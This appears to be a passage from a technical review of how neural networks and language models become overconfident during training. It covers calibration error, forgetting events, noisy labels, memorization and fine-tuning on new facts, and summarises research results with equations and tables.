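The onset of overconfidence after epoch 60 seems to reflect the training schedule, because that is when Xie and colleagues first cut the learning rate. Mukhoti and colleagues made their first cut at epoch 150, and their run, with the same architecture and images, had its lowest validation ECE at epoch 151. Large steps probably keep the network from fitting individual training images closely, and smaller steps let it do so.

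The gap can also open without a cut in the learning rate. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) trained a small vision transformer at a constant learning rate to tell cars from trucks, with 100 passes over 10,000 images. At batch 608, test error was still high, but the model was well calibrated on both training and test images. By batch 992, it gave most of its answers a confidence of 0.9 or more, and test ECE was rising even though test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, training error was near zero and test ECE was close to test error. Calibration started to degrade when training and test error began to diverge, as the theory suggests.

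Carrell and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb. Test ECE can't exceed training ECE plus the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr|$$

In the paper's experiments, training ECE stayed close to zero, and the difference between test and training ECE never exceeded the gap between test and training error. The experiments checked this during training on several architectures, from older convolutional networks to transformers. The result is empirical and has not been proved, and the paper notes that it doesn't hold universally. Where it does hold, test ECE is at most approximately the gap between test and training error.

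For a network that has learned its training set perfectly, the ceiling is simply its test error. It reaches the ceiling when it is certain of every answer, because confidence is then 1 and the distance to accuracy is the error rate. Several finished runs come close:

| Finished run, ordinary cross-entropy | Test error | Test ECE | ECE as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues | 4.95% | 4.35% | 88% |
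| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues | 23.30% | 17.52% | 75% |
| ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues | 23.25% | 9.19% | 40% |
| Vision transformer on CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues | 12.39% | 9.56% | 77% |
| Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge, Xie and colleagues | 18.69% | 17.24% | 92% |
| Llama3-8B on SciQ, Xie and colleagues | 6.60% | 6.42% | 97% |

The fine-tuned language model's ECE comes closest to its error rate. The model answers 81% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and if it is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 98.5%. The two ResNet-50 runs on CIFAR-100 have nearly identical error rates, but one has almost twice the ECE of the other. They differ in length (350 epochs against 200), learning-rate schedule and perhaps other settings. A developer can therefore use the error rate to judge how bad calibration might get, but not how bad it is.

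### Loss curvature as a warning sign

All of these researchers measured calibration directly. Morosini and colleagues, whose margin bounds link calibration to curvature in theory, also measured the two together during training. They measured curvature as sharpness, which is roughly how much the loss curves in its most curved direction. Sharpness tends to grow during training until it is comparable to the inverse of the learning rate. Training steps then start to overshoot and the loss oscillates, a state known as the edge of stability.

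Sharpness is expensive to compute, so they used a very small network, with two hidden layers of 200 units each, and 5,000 training images from CIFAR-10. They trained it with five optimizers, at four learning rates each:

- gradient descent (GD), which uses the whole training set for every step;
- stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small batches;
- AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately;
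- Muon, which evens out the size of the step across directions, so that steep ones count for less;
- sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little.

Training ECE was small at the start, rose as the network approached the edge of stability, peaked at about the same time as sharpness, and then fell. Carrell and colleagues had described training ECE as near zero throughout, which doesn't fit well with this rise and fall. They used larger networks, and their main experiments had two classes instead of ten, so the two results may hold in different settings.

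The correlations with sharpness over the course of training were as follows:

| | GD | SGD | SAM | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ECE | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Test ECE | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

For three of the optimizers, sharpness correlates almost perfectly with test ECE. For AdamW and Muon, the correlations on test data vary so much between learning rates (standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.28) that neither is clearly different from zero. These are the two optimizers tested that developers of large language models commonly use. With Muon, training ECE dropped to nearly zero while test ECE stayed high. Morosini and colleagues attribute this to unusually large margins on the training images, which leave the network overconfident on test images near the boundary between classes.

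Even the high correlations are of limited use for early warning, because sharpness and training ECE peaked together, so a rise in sharpness gave no lead time. There is also no fixed level of sharpness that would work as a warning threshold. SAM kept sharpness lower than GD and SGD did, but its training ECE peaked about as high. A sixth optimizer, BulkSGD, which removes the steepest directions from every step, had a much lower peak in training ECE even though its sharpness rose into the thousands.

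High sharpness can also occur with underconfidence. When Morosini and colleagues trained the same network with squared error instead of cross-entropy, both sharpness and ECE rose and stayed high. Squared error pulls the correct logit toward 1 and the nine others toward 0, and the softmax turns these values into a confidence of $e/(e+9) \approx 0.23$, however accurate the network is. The result also confirms that the endless growth in confidence comes from cross-entropy, not from neural networks in general.

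Measuring test ECE takes one run of the network over a held-out set, which requires far less compute than calculating curvature. Curvature would be worth using as a proxy for test ECE only if it changed earlier, and in these experiments it didn't.

Good calibration on training data doesn't carry over to test data either. Muon had one of the lowest peaks in training ECE and SAM one of the higher ones. But when Morosini and colleagues trained a larger network, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10, SAM had a test ECE of 0.020 and Muon 0.065. They then added two penalties to the loss, one for changes in predictions and one for changes in margins when the image changes slightly. Muon's test ECE fell to 0.019, and its accuracy rose slightly. SAM's test ECE was already low and fell only to 0.017.

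### Anchoring later training to an early model

If a network is best calibrated early on, one can try to preserve what it knew at that point. Xie and colleagues first train a model in the ordinary way up to an epoch that they choose on validation data, and freeze a copy of it. They then continue with two extra terms in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

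Here $p$ is the current prediction for a training example, $p^{\text{early}}$ is the frozen copy's prediction for the same example, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The third distribution, $q$, comes from the frozen copy's internal features. Each class has a prototype, which is the average of its training examples' features, and $q$ gives a class more probability the closer the example's features are to that class's prototype. The recommended values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are between 0.1 and 0.3.

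It's easy to see why this stops confidence from growing forever. Leave out the last term and take a single training example. The loss is then lowest when the correct class has the probability

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \alpha\, p_y^{\text{early}}}{1 + \alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, if an image's correct class had an early probability of 0.6, the loss is lowest when that probability reaches 0.933. If the early probability was 0.99, the loss is lowest at 0.998. Ordinary cross-entropy would push both toward 1. The new targets can be reached with finite logits, and they are lower for examples that looked doubtful early on. In ordinary training, Xie and colleagues found that the network gradually became almost as confident on the images it had been uncertain about at epoch 60 as on the rest.

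The improvement is large and costs little accuracy:

| | ECE, ordinary | ECE, anchored | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 3.36% | 0.54% | 94.57% | 94.63% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 9.19% | 1.28% | 76.75% | 77.66% |
| Llama3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 17.24% | 3.60% | 81.31% | 80.94% |
| Llama3-8B, SciQ | 6.42% | 2.19% | 93.40% | 93.90% |

Some of the benefit of anchoring remains on unfamiliar questions. After fine-tuning on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions, Llama's ECE on the common-sense questions of CommonsenseQA was 25.4% in the ordinary run and 12.5% in the anchored one, which is still a lot of overconfidence.

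The experiments don't quite settle why the early model works. Xie and colleagues think that it retains information about which examples are uncertain. In support, they report that anchoring to a later model, which was more accurate but worse calibrated, gave an ECE of 6.24% on CIFAR-100 and didn't help at all on ARC-Easy. But a later model is also more confident on average, so its predictions restrain the training less. A fairer test would use a late model with its average confidence scaled down to match the early model's.

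The paper's comparison with a dozen other methods also leaves out the simplest one, temperature scaling of the finished model. Temperature scaling is known to work poorly when the test data differ from the training data, which is a good reason to look for alternatives, but it is a strong baseline on ordinary test sets.

### What stopping early costs

One could also just stop training at the best-calibrated epoch. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, argue that this mixes up two things. Held-out loss is the sum of a part that rescaling can remove and a part that it can't. If $g$ stands for any function that remaps the model's output probabilities, then

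$$\text{loss}(f) = \underbrace{\text{loss}(f) - \min_g \text{loss}(g \circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g \text{loss}(g \circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Calibration error in this sense is the amount by which the best possible remapping of the model's outputs could reduce the loss, similar to the quantity that Błasiok and colleagues studied. It differs from ECE. Refinement error is the loss that remains after that remapping, so it reflects how well the model separates the classes, regardless of how confident it is.

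Berta and colleagues tracked both parts while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that they reached their minimums at different epochs. The epoch with the lowest validation loss minimized neither part. They also proved, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that the two parts need different amounts of regularization.

They advise using training for refinement and correcting calibration afterwards. After each epoch, they fit a single temperature on validation data and record the loss after rescaling. They then keep the checkpoint with the lowest rescaled loss, together with its temperature. They report that this rule gives lower test loss than ordinary early stopping across several architectures and kinds of data.

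The ResNet-50 run by Mukhoti and colleagues shows what is at stake:

| Checkpoint | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 151, lowest validation ECE | 7.34% | 1.69% |
| Epoch 153, lowest validation loss | 6.69% | 2.28% |
| Epoch 350, end of the run | 4.95% | 4.35% |
| Epoch 350, after temperature scaling | 4.95% | 1.35% |

Stopping at epoch 151 gives up 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for better calibration. After rescaling, the finished network is both more accurate and better calibrated than the epoch-151 checkpoint. Rescaling that checkpoint too might improve its ECE but would leave its error rate at 7.34%.

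Rescaling changes which answers pass a confidence filter. Before rescaling, 95.9% of the test images had a confidence of 0.99 or above. Afterwards only 7.3% did, and all but about two of those 733 answers were right. The filter now excludes nearly all the wrong answers, but it also rejects thousands of correct ones, because a single temperature lowers confidence on all images and can't single out those the network gets wrong.

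ECE did rise after its early minimum, but this doesn't show that the later epochs were harmful overall. On this run they made the network more accurate, and most of the damage to calibration was reversible, at least for test images that resemble the training set.

### From image classifiers to language models

Nearly all of these runs go through a small dataset dozens or hundreds of times, while language model pretraining is mostly one pass over new text. Carrell and colleagues tested how much this difference matters, using five million images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one model repeatedly on the same 10,000 images and a second on a million images, each seen once, so that both models processed the same total number of images.

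The two models had similar test ECE until about batch 500. After that, ECE rose in the model trained on repeated images and fell toward zero in the one trained on fresh images. Test error alone didn't explain the difference, since the model trained on fresh images stayed well calibrated even early in training, when its error was still high. But among models trained repeatedly on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, those with higher test error also had higher final ECE.

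This is the best controlled evidence that repetition, rather than the length of training, causes the gap. It supports the theoretical expectation that pretraining should leave language models reasonably well calibrated. But telling cars from trucks is an easy task with two possible answers and hardly any ambiguity, whereas the next word of a text is often uncertain even for a perfect model. A low average ECE could also hide overconfidence on passages that the corpus repeats.

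Small runs are a better guide to supervised fine-tuning, where developers often make several passes over a limited set of examples. ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions, and Llama's results on it look much like those of an image classifier that has learned its training set. The main difference is that the changes happen faster in Llama. For their language models, Xie and colleagues used either the pretrained model or a copy after just 5 to 15 steps of fine-tuning as the anchor. If the best-calibrated model comes that early, testing once per epoch is far too infrequent, and the first test has to come before fine-tuning begins.

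Even this evidence covers only models that learn to pick an option from A to D, with the correct letter as the label. It doesn't cover free-text answers, preference pairs or rewards, where the loss is different and the model may be learning from its own output. Morosini and colleagues limit their findings to small image tasks and leave language models to later work. The epochs and sharpness values from these experiments won't transfer to large models, but comparing performance on training examples with performance on held-out examples might, provided the developers know which questions the model has already seen.

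## Single examples and facts: memorization, forgetting and confident guesses

Researchers follow individual examples across checkpoints to find out whether the model's confident errors at the end of training were there all along. This also helps explain where a confident answer comes from. The model may have memorized a rare but true fact, such as an obscure author's birthday, in which case its confidence is justified. It may have memorized a wrong label in the training data. Or it may have seen nothing about the question and still give one answer a high probability.

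### Forgetting events

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, recorded how often image classifiers lose an answer they already had. Let $\mathrm{acc}_i^t$ be 1 if the network classifies training example $i$ correctly at step $t$, and 0 otherwise. A forgetting event is a step at which this value drops:

$$\mathrm{acc}_i^{t} > \mathrm{acc}_i^{t+1}$$

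An example is unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again. Testing every example after every step would take too much computation, so Toneva and colleagues checked each one only when it came up in a training batch. Their counts of forgetting events are therefore lower bounds.

Toneva and colleagues found that 91.7% of the training examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were unforgettable in all five runs. When they scrambled each digit's pixels in the same way, the share fell to 75.3%, and on CIFAR-10 it was 31.3%. The number of forgetting events depends mostly on the image rather than chance, since the counts from two runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.89. Unforgettable images tend to be obvious, like a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones are ambiguous or unusual. When the researchers changed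 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the mislabeled images were the most forgotten, and none of them was unforgettable.

The more often the network forgot an image, the further the correct class's logit was below the highest other logit at those moments (the rank correlation with this margin was −0.74). So the network often misclassified frequently forgotten images by a wide margin, not just narrowly, and a wide margin usually means high confidence in the wrong class.

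All of this concerns training images, and by the end of a long run the network fits nearly all of them. A high count identifies an image that is hard for the network, but doesn't show how the network will respond to similar images it wasn't trained on.

### Clean labels before wrong ones

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small network for one epoch from 100 random starting points. On real data, it classified many examples correctly in almost every run and many others wrongly in almost every run. On random data, examples differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. They concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorize exceptions later.

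A wrong label is an exception of this kind. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, but it later memorized the wrong labels.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss explains this order. For each training example, the gradient with respect to the network's logits is $p - y$, the predicted probabilities minus the label (1 for the labeled class and 0 for the rest). On a correctly labeled image, this difference shrinks as the network learns. On a mislabeled image, such as a dog labeled "cat", it grows, because the network's prediction moves further from the label as it gets better at recognizing dogs. Once the network has learned the clean images, the mislabeled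 ones dominate the gradient.

Liu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, if the data has slightly fewer dimensions than examples. The classifier first gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabeled points, but with enough training it memorizes every wrong label. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) derives two similar stages for a two-layer convolutional network.

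However, a network can fit wrong labels before clean ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), a three-layer network trained on MNIST with 5% or 20% wrong labels was better at reproducing the wrong labels than the clean ones after the first epoch. Each training step used the whole dataset. The mislabeled group is small, so one update can lower its loss by more per example. With the small batches normally used in training, each batch contains different wrong labels, and the effect weakens or may disappear.

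### One mislabeled image

A toy calculation shows what this looks like for a single picture. Suppose a picture of a dog has the label "cat", and the network chooses between these two classes. Let $m$ be the logit for "dog" minus the logit for "cat", so that the probability of "dog" is $\sigma(m)$. Split it into $m = u + v$, where $u$ comes from features that all dogs share and $v$ from details unique to this picture. The correctly labeled dogs in the training set push $u$ up in proportion to their own remaining error. The wrong label pushes $v$ down in proportion to the picture's error, which is $\sigma(m)$. If a single picture has a tenth of the influence, then

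$$\frac{du}{dt} = 1 - \sigma(u), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -0.1\,\sigma(u+v)$$

Starting from $u = v = 0$, with time in arbitrary units, the picture goes through the following stages:

| Time | Error on correctly labeled dogs | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
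| 200 | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Around time 13 the two pushes balance, at 0.08 upward and 0.1 × 0.81 downward. After that, the push toward the wrong label is stronger. The network's answer changes to "cat" shortly before time 60, but its confidence in "cat" doesn't reach 0.95 until after time 400. Between those times, the network's answer is wrong, but a filter set at 0.95 would still stop it.

Training accuracy is misleading here because it compares the answer with the assigned label. It counts the picture as an error while the network is right and as a success once the network has memorized the wrong label. Someone without labels would see confidence rise to 0.81, fall to 0.5 and rise again with a different answer. The dip shows that the answer is changing, but not whether the change is an improvement, because a correctly labeled picture that the network learns late can go through the same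 dip.

Liu and colleagues prevent the second half of this trajectory by adding a term to the loss:

$$\lambda \ln\bigl(1 - \langle p, t\rangle\bigr)$$

Here $t$ is a target computed from the network's own earlier outputs, and $\langle p, t\rangle$ is large when the current prediction $p$ agrees with it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 run, adding the regularization term stopped the network from memorizing the wrong labels. However, the term falls without limit as $p$ and $t$ both approach certainty, so it protects against wrong labels but not against overconfidence in general.

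### Telling mislabeled images from rare ones

If hard examples look different early in training, a developer could try to list them after a few epochs. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) proposed a score called EL2N in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*. It is the length of the error vector $p - y$, averaged over several training runs. In the toy example at time 13, the mislabeled picture would score 1.15 and the correctly labeled dogs 0.11.

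Paul and colleagues used the score to remove easy examples. Using scores from a few epochs into training, they could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Dropping a quarter of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

Only part of this result has held up. The original paper also reported that a related score, based on the size of each example's gradient, worked before any training. Andreas Kirsch later traced that finding to a bug in the software library Flax, and the corrected paper withdraws it. The EL2N result after a few epochs still holds, but scores from a single run work less well than averages over ten runs. This is a serious drawback for large models, which developers usually train only once.

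Forgetting counts take longer to become informative. Paul and colleagues report that in a 200-epoch run, Toneva and colleagues' ranking of CIFAR-10 images by forgetting count resembled the final ranking after about 25 epochs and settled after 75.

A high early score also doesn't show why an example is hard. A mislabeled dog and a correctly labeled dog of a rare breed can have the same error, even though the network should memorize the rare breed and ignore the wrong label.

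*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) addresses this by averaging each image's margin over the whole run. The margin at each epoch is the assigned class's logit minus the largest other logit. A mislabeled image should have a lower average because the network predicts a different class for part of the run. To decide how low an average must be to flag an image, the method adds fake examples that behave like mislabeled ones and uses their averages to set a threshold.

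Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found a way to separate the causes. They split the training set in half, trained a network on the first half until it got every example right, and then continued training on the second alone. For each example in the first half, they recorded the epoch after which the network never classified it correctly again.

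In this second phase, networks forget mislabeled examples quickly and rare examples slowly. They mostly remember examples that are merely complex, such as CIFAR-10 photographs mixed in with simple digits. Networks probably forget mislabeled examples faster than rare ones because many images in the second half contradict a wrong label, while few contradict the correct label of a rare example.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the forgetting time identified the mislabeled images with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.90 for measures from the first phase, including the number of forgetting events. The method also works on text. In a set of film reviews, all ten of the quickly forgotten sentences that Maini and colleagues list had the wrong label, including one that called a piece brilliant but was labeled "negative".

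A network can also quickly forget correctly labeled examples. When a network learned to tell horses from airplanes, the images it forgot first included horses against the sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. It had relied on the background, so it would probably misclassify similar new images. This is one of the few cases where the history of training examples points to errors on unseen ones. But the test can't give an early warning, because it starts only after the first phase of training is complete.

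### Confident answers about unknown people

Researchers can test how confident language models are about things that never occurred in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on artificial biographies. Each invented person has a unique name and six attributes: birthdate, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of residence. The same people appear repeatedly in differently worded biographies, so the models have to learn the facts rather than the sentences.

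Learning went through three phases:

1. The models quickly learned how common each attribute value is overall.
2. Performance then stayed flat for a period whose length was nearly proportional to the number of people.
3. Finally, the models learned which attributes belonged to which person.

Zucchet and colleagues tested for unjustified confidence on another 16,000 people who never appeared in training. For such a person, a model can do no better than predict each birthplace at its overall frequency. The loss from doing this is the no-knowledge baseline, and any higher loss shows that the predictions deviate from those frequencies.

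Suppose there are 200 equally common birthplaces, so the baseline loss is $\ln 200 \approx 5.30$. If a model gives one arbitrary city a probability of 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other cities, its top guess is right once in 200 times, and its average loss is 5.96.

Loss on unknown people rose above the baseline shortly after the flat phase, just as the models began to learn facts about the people in the training data. Before then, the models had learned nothing about individuals, and their predictions reflected this. Afterwards, they made confident predictions about both known and unknown people, though their average confidence was lower for unknown people. Confidence therefore still helped to distinguish the two groups, but it was no longer calibrated.

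The errors appeared at the same time as the knowledge, so they gave no advance warning. Zucchet and colleagues found an earlier change inside the network. During the flat phase, the model increasingly attended to the person's name when it was about to predict an attribute. This change could signal that both knowledge and confident guesses are about to appear, but it couldn't be used to predict how overconfident the guesses will be.

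This result seems to conflict with the theory that training on fresh text corrects overconfidence, probably because the new sentences were always about the same people. After each person's first few appearances, training no longer penalized confident guesses about people the model had not seen. Real text keeps introducing new names, which should correct such guesses. However, Zucchet and colleagues saw little change when they gradually added people during training, so an occasional new name may not be enough.

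Invented people are also convenient for monitoring because nobody has to find out the right answers. But real names contain information. A Finnish surname, for example, makes a birthplace in Finland more likely, so a model can justifiably be more confident than it would be from how common each birthplace is overall.

### New facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often confronts a model with facts that it didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, examined what this does to the facts it already knows. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model each question with ten different prompts, once with the most likely answer and 16 times with random sampling, and sorted the facts into four categories:

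| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Any |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Any |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. After 5 to 10 epochs, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, it had fitted most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. The unknown examples had done little harm by then, and most of the damage came later, as the model fitted them.

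A linear formula described test accuracy well across epochs and mixtures ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,n$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of the fine-tuning set made up of known examples the model has already fitted, and $n$ is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the examples are known and half unknown, accuracy would be 40.6% once the model has fitted all the known examples and 36.4% once it has also fitted the unknown ones.

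The effect was strongest when every fine-tuning example was unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions then fell from 95.6% at the best epoch to 55.8% after 50 epochs. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%. So the loss comes from the new facts, not simply from longer training.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). When they fine-tuned the smallest model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then dropped by about 15 percentage points while it learned the new facts.

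To find the cause, they taught the model facts about invented places, some with name-like labels such as "Bergadena" and others with random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen 39 points from its peak with the name-like labels and at most 4 points with the codes, so the number of new facts alone can't explain the loss. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it becomes more likely to place cities with similar representations, such as Milan, in Greece too.

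Their theoretical account suggests which known facts are most at risk. Let $m$ be the margin of the correct answer's logit over its best rival before fine-tuning. Let $S$ be the total squared overlap between the internal representations of the known subject and all the new ones, $d$ the dimension of those representations and $\eta$ the learning rate. The probability of forgetting the fact is then approximately

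$$g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right)$$

for some decreasing function $g$. A fact with four times the overlap needs twice the margin to be equally safe. If this is right, the future errors already look different before fine-tuning begins: they have small margins and many similar new neighbours. But the main experiments varied the overlap and the number of new facts, not the margin, so the role of the margin remains a prediction. Kaplan and colleagues also present the account as a way to predict orderings, not exact probabilities.

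Two changes to fine-tuning reduced the damage. The first penalized the model when its output differed from that of an early fine-tuned copy. This cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The method resembles the anchoring Xie and colleagues used to preserve calibration. The second change, updating only the attention layers, also protected the old facts, but the model then learned almost none of the new ones.

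Neither result shows directly that the new errors are confident, because both papers count a wrong answer to a previously known question as a hallucination, whatever its probability. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes more direct evidence from Sun and colleagues (2025), who found that after a model learned new facts, the words in the answers to those facts became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. Such errors could well be overconfident, but testing that would require recording the probability of the wrong answers at each epoch.

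### Predicting which passages a model will memorize

Researchers have tested predictions of which individual passages a finished model will memorize verbatim. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints and a known order of training data. They count a passage as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens and always picking the most likely next token, reproduces the following 32 exactly.

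They then asked whether the passages that a checkpoint had already memorized were the ones that the finished model would reproduce. Precision is the share of the predicted passages that the finished model did memorize, and recall is the share of its memorized passages that the checkpoint had identified. For the 12-billion-parameter model, tested on passages from the part of the data that all the checkpoints had seen, the results were:

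| Share of training completed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 |
| 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

A passage that the model memorizes early usually stays memorized. But after 16% of training, the model had still not memorized half of the passages it would eventually reproduce. Using a smaller model to predict what the larger one would memorize also missed most of the passages. A fully trained model with 70 million parameters had a precision of 0.956 but a recall of only 0.197. These figures correct an earlier draft, in which an error in the analysis code made recall from the checkpoints look much higher.

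Exact reproduction is a strict test of memorization, and the loss on a passage can change gradually before a model passes it. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked 128 passages, half of which the finished model had memorized, through the training of several Pythia models. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on the memorized passages diverged from the average loss on the others within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training.

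They also fitted a simple classifier to predict which passages the finished model would memorize. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the loss alone gave 84.4% accuracy. Adding measures of how strongly each passage's gradient aligned with the model's updates raised accuracy to 90.6%.

The classifier would be less useful for monitoring than these results suggest. Half of the passages in the test were memorized, but the share in a real corpus would be far smaller. If one passage in a hundred ends up memorized and the classifier is as accurate on those passages as on the rest, only about 9% of the passages it flags would end up memorized. The classifier also learned from labels showing whether the finished model had memorized each passage, and those labels don't exist while a run is still going on. The gradient measures also take too much compute to calculate for a whole dataset.

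Memorization can also fade. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages into the training data 256 times each and tested the models at regular intervals. Memorization rose during the insertions, peaked when they ended and then declined. Models that saw the passages late in training remembered them better at the end than models that saw them early. So a prediction from an early checkpoint can fail because of what developers add or leave out later. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, still lists predicting memorized passages as an open problem.

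### Which signals need labels

Most of these signals need labels, but the labels don't always have to be correct. A forgetting event depends only on whether the model's prediction matches the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. This is why such signals can help find labeling errors. Showing that a model's confident answer is false requires a correct answer from another source.

| Signal | What it requires | When it becomes available |
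|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | Assigned labels | After about 25 of 200 epochs |
| EL2N | Assigned labels, preferably several runs | After a few epochs |
| Second-split forgetting | Assigned labels and a second set of data | After training on the first set |
| Confidence about invented people | Overall frequencies of the answers | As soon as the model learns facts about individuals |
| Loss of known facts | True answers to held-out questions | As the model fits new facts |
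| Memorized passages | The original text | From the first checkpoint, but incomplete |

A developer without labels could still save each answer and its confidence at every checkpoint and count how often the answer changes. This would have caught the dog picture's change to "cat" while the model's confidence in the wrong answer was still near 0.5. It would miss an invented person if the model gave the same city for them at every checkpoint. A stable answer isn't evidence of a correct one, so a record of changes works best alongside questions whose answers the model can't know.

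## Released pretraining checkpoints: does calibration drift before fine-tuning?

A language model that makes one pass over fresh text should stay roughly calibrated, because overconfidence raises its loss on the next batch. Anyone can check this on released checkpoints, but few people have. Most studies of these checkpoints track loss or accuracy, and most calibration studies test only finished models. The most direct evidence dates from 2023 and covers one small model.

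### Calibration during the training of Pythia

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, used Pythia, the open model family that also served for the memorization studies. They took the version with 1.4 billion parameters and tested it after 256 and 512 training steps, then at 2,000, 4,000 and so on, doubling up to 128,000, and finally at the last step, 143,000. At each checkpoint they measured ECE on three tasks:

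- predicting the next token at a random position in held-out text from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus;
- predicting the first token of a name in sentences from Wikipedia;
- answering MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, with five solved examples in the prompt.

On held-out text, accuracy and calibration both improved very early. After that, accuracy kept growing while ECE stayed low.

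The Wikipedia names showed the start of training more clearly. At the earliest checkpoints the model got almost none of them right, whatever its confidence, so any answer it gave with high confidence was overconfident. Further training improved both accuracy and calibration on this task. Overconfidence therefore started high and shrank, the reverse of what happens in an image classifier. However, the Pile includes Wikipedia, so the model may have trained on many of these sentences.

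MMLU accuracy barely rose above chance during the run. ECE fell for most of training but was higher at step 143,000 than at the previous checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest the increase may be a sign of overfitting, but leave this as a hypothesis because Pythia has no later checkpoints.

Overfitting isn't a very convincing explanation, since it should also have affected the held-out Pile text, where ECE stayed low. If confidence is the largest of the four letter probabilities, it can't be below 0.25. For a model that is guessing, with accuracy at 25%, ECE is then about equal to average confidence minus 0.25, so it measures how strongly the model prefers one letter over the others. Raising average confidence from 0.30 to 0.35 would double ECE from 0.05 to 0.10, so a slightly stronger preference for "A" at the end of training would be enough to produce a rise.

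Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so 14 more fall between steps 128,000 and 143,000. Measuring ECE at these checkpoints would show whether it rose gradually or only the last checkpoint was unusual.

### A small rise in GPT-2

Durai (2025) reports in *Phases of Uncertainty* that calibration gets worse partway through training. He trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, for 3,000 steps on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and repeated the run with five random seeds. He measured confidence by how far the model's next-token probabilities were from a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

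| | Steps 50–1,500 | Steps 1,550–2,900 | Steps 2,950–3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform (nats) | 9.471 | 9.523 | 9.529 |
| ECE on WikiText-2 | 0.0049 | 0.0058 | 0.0057 |
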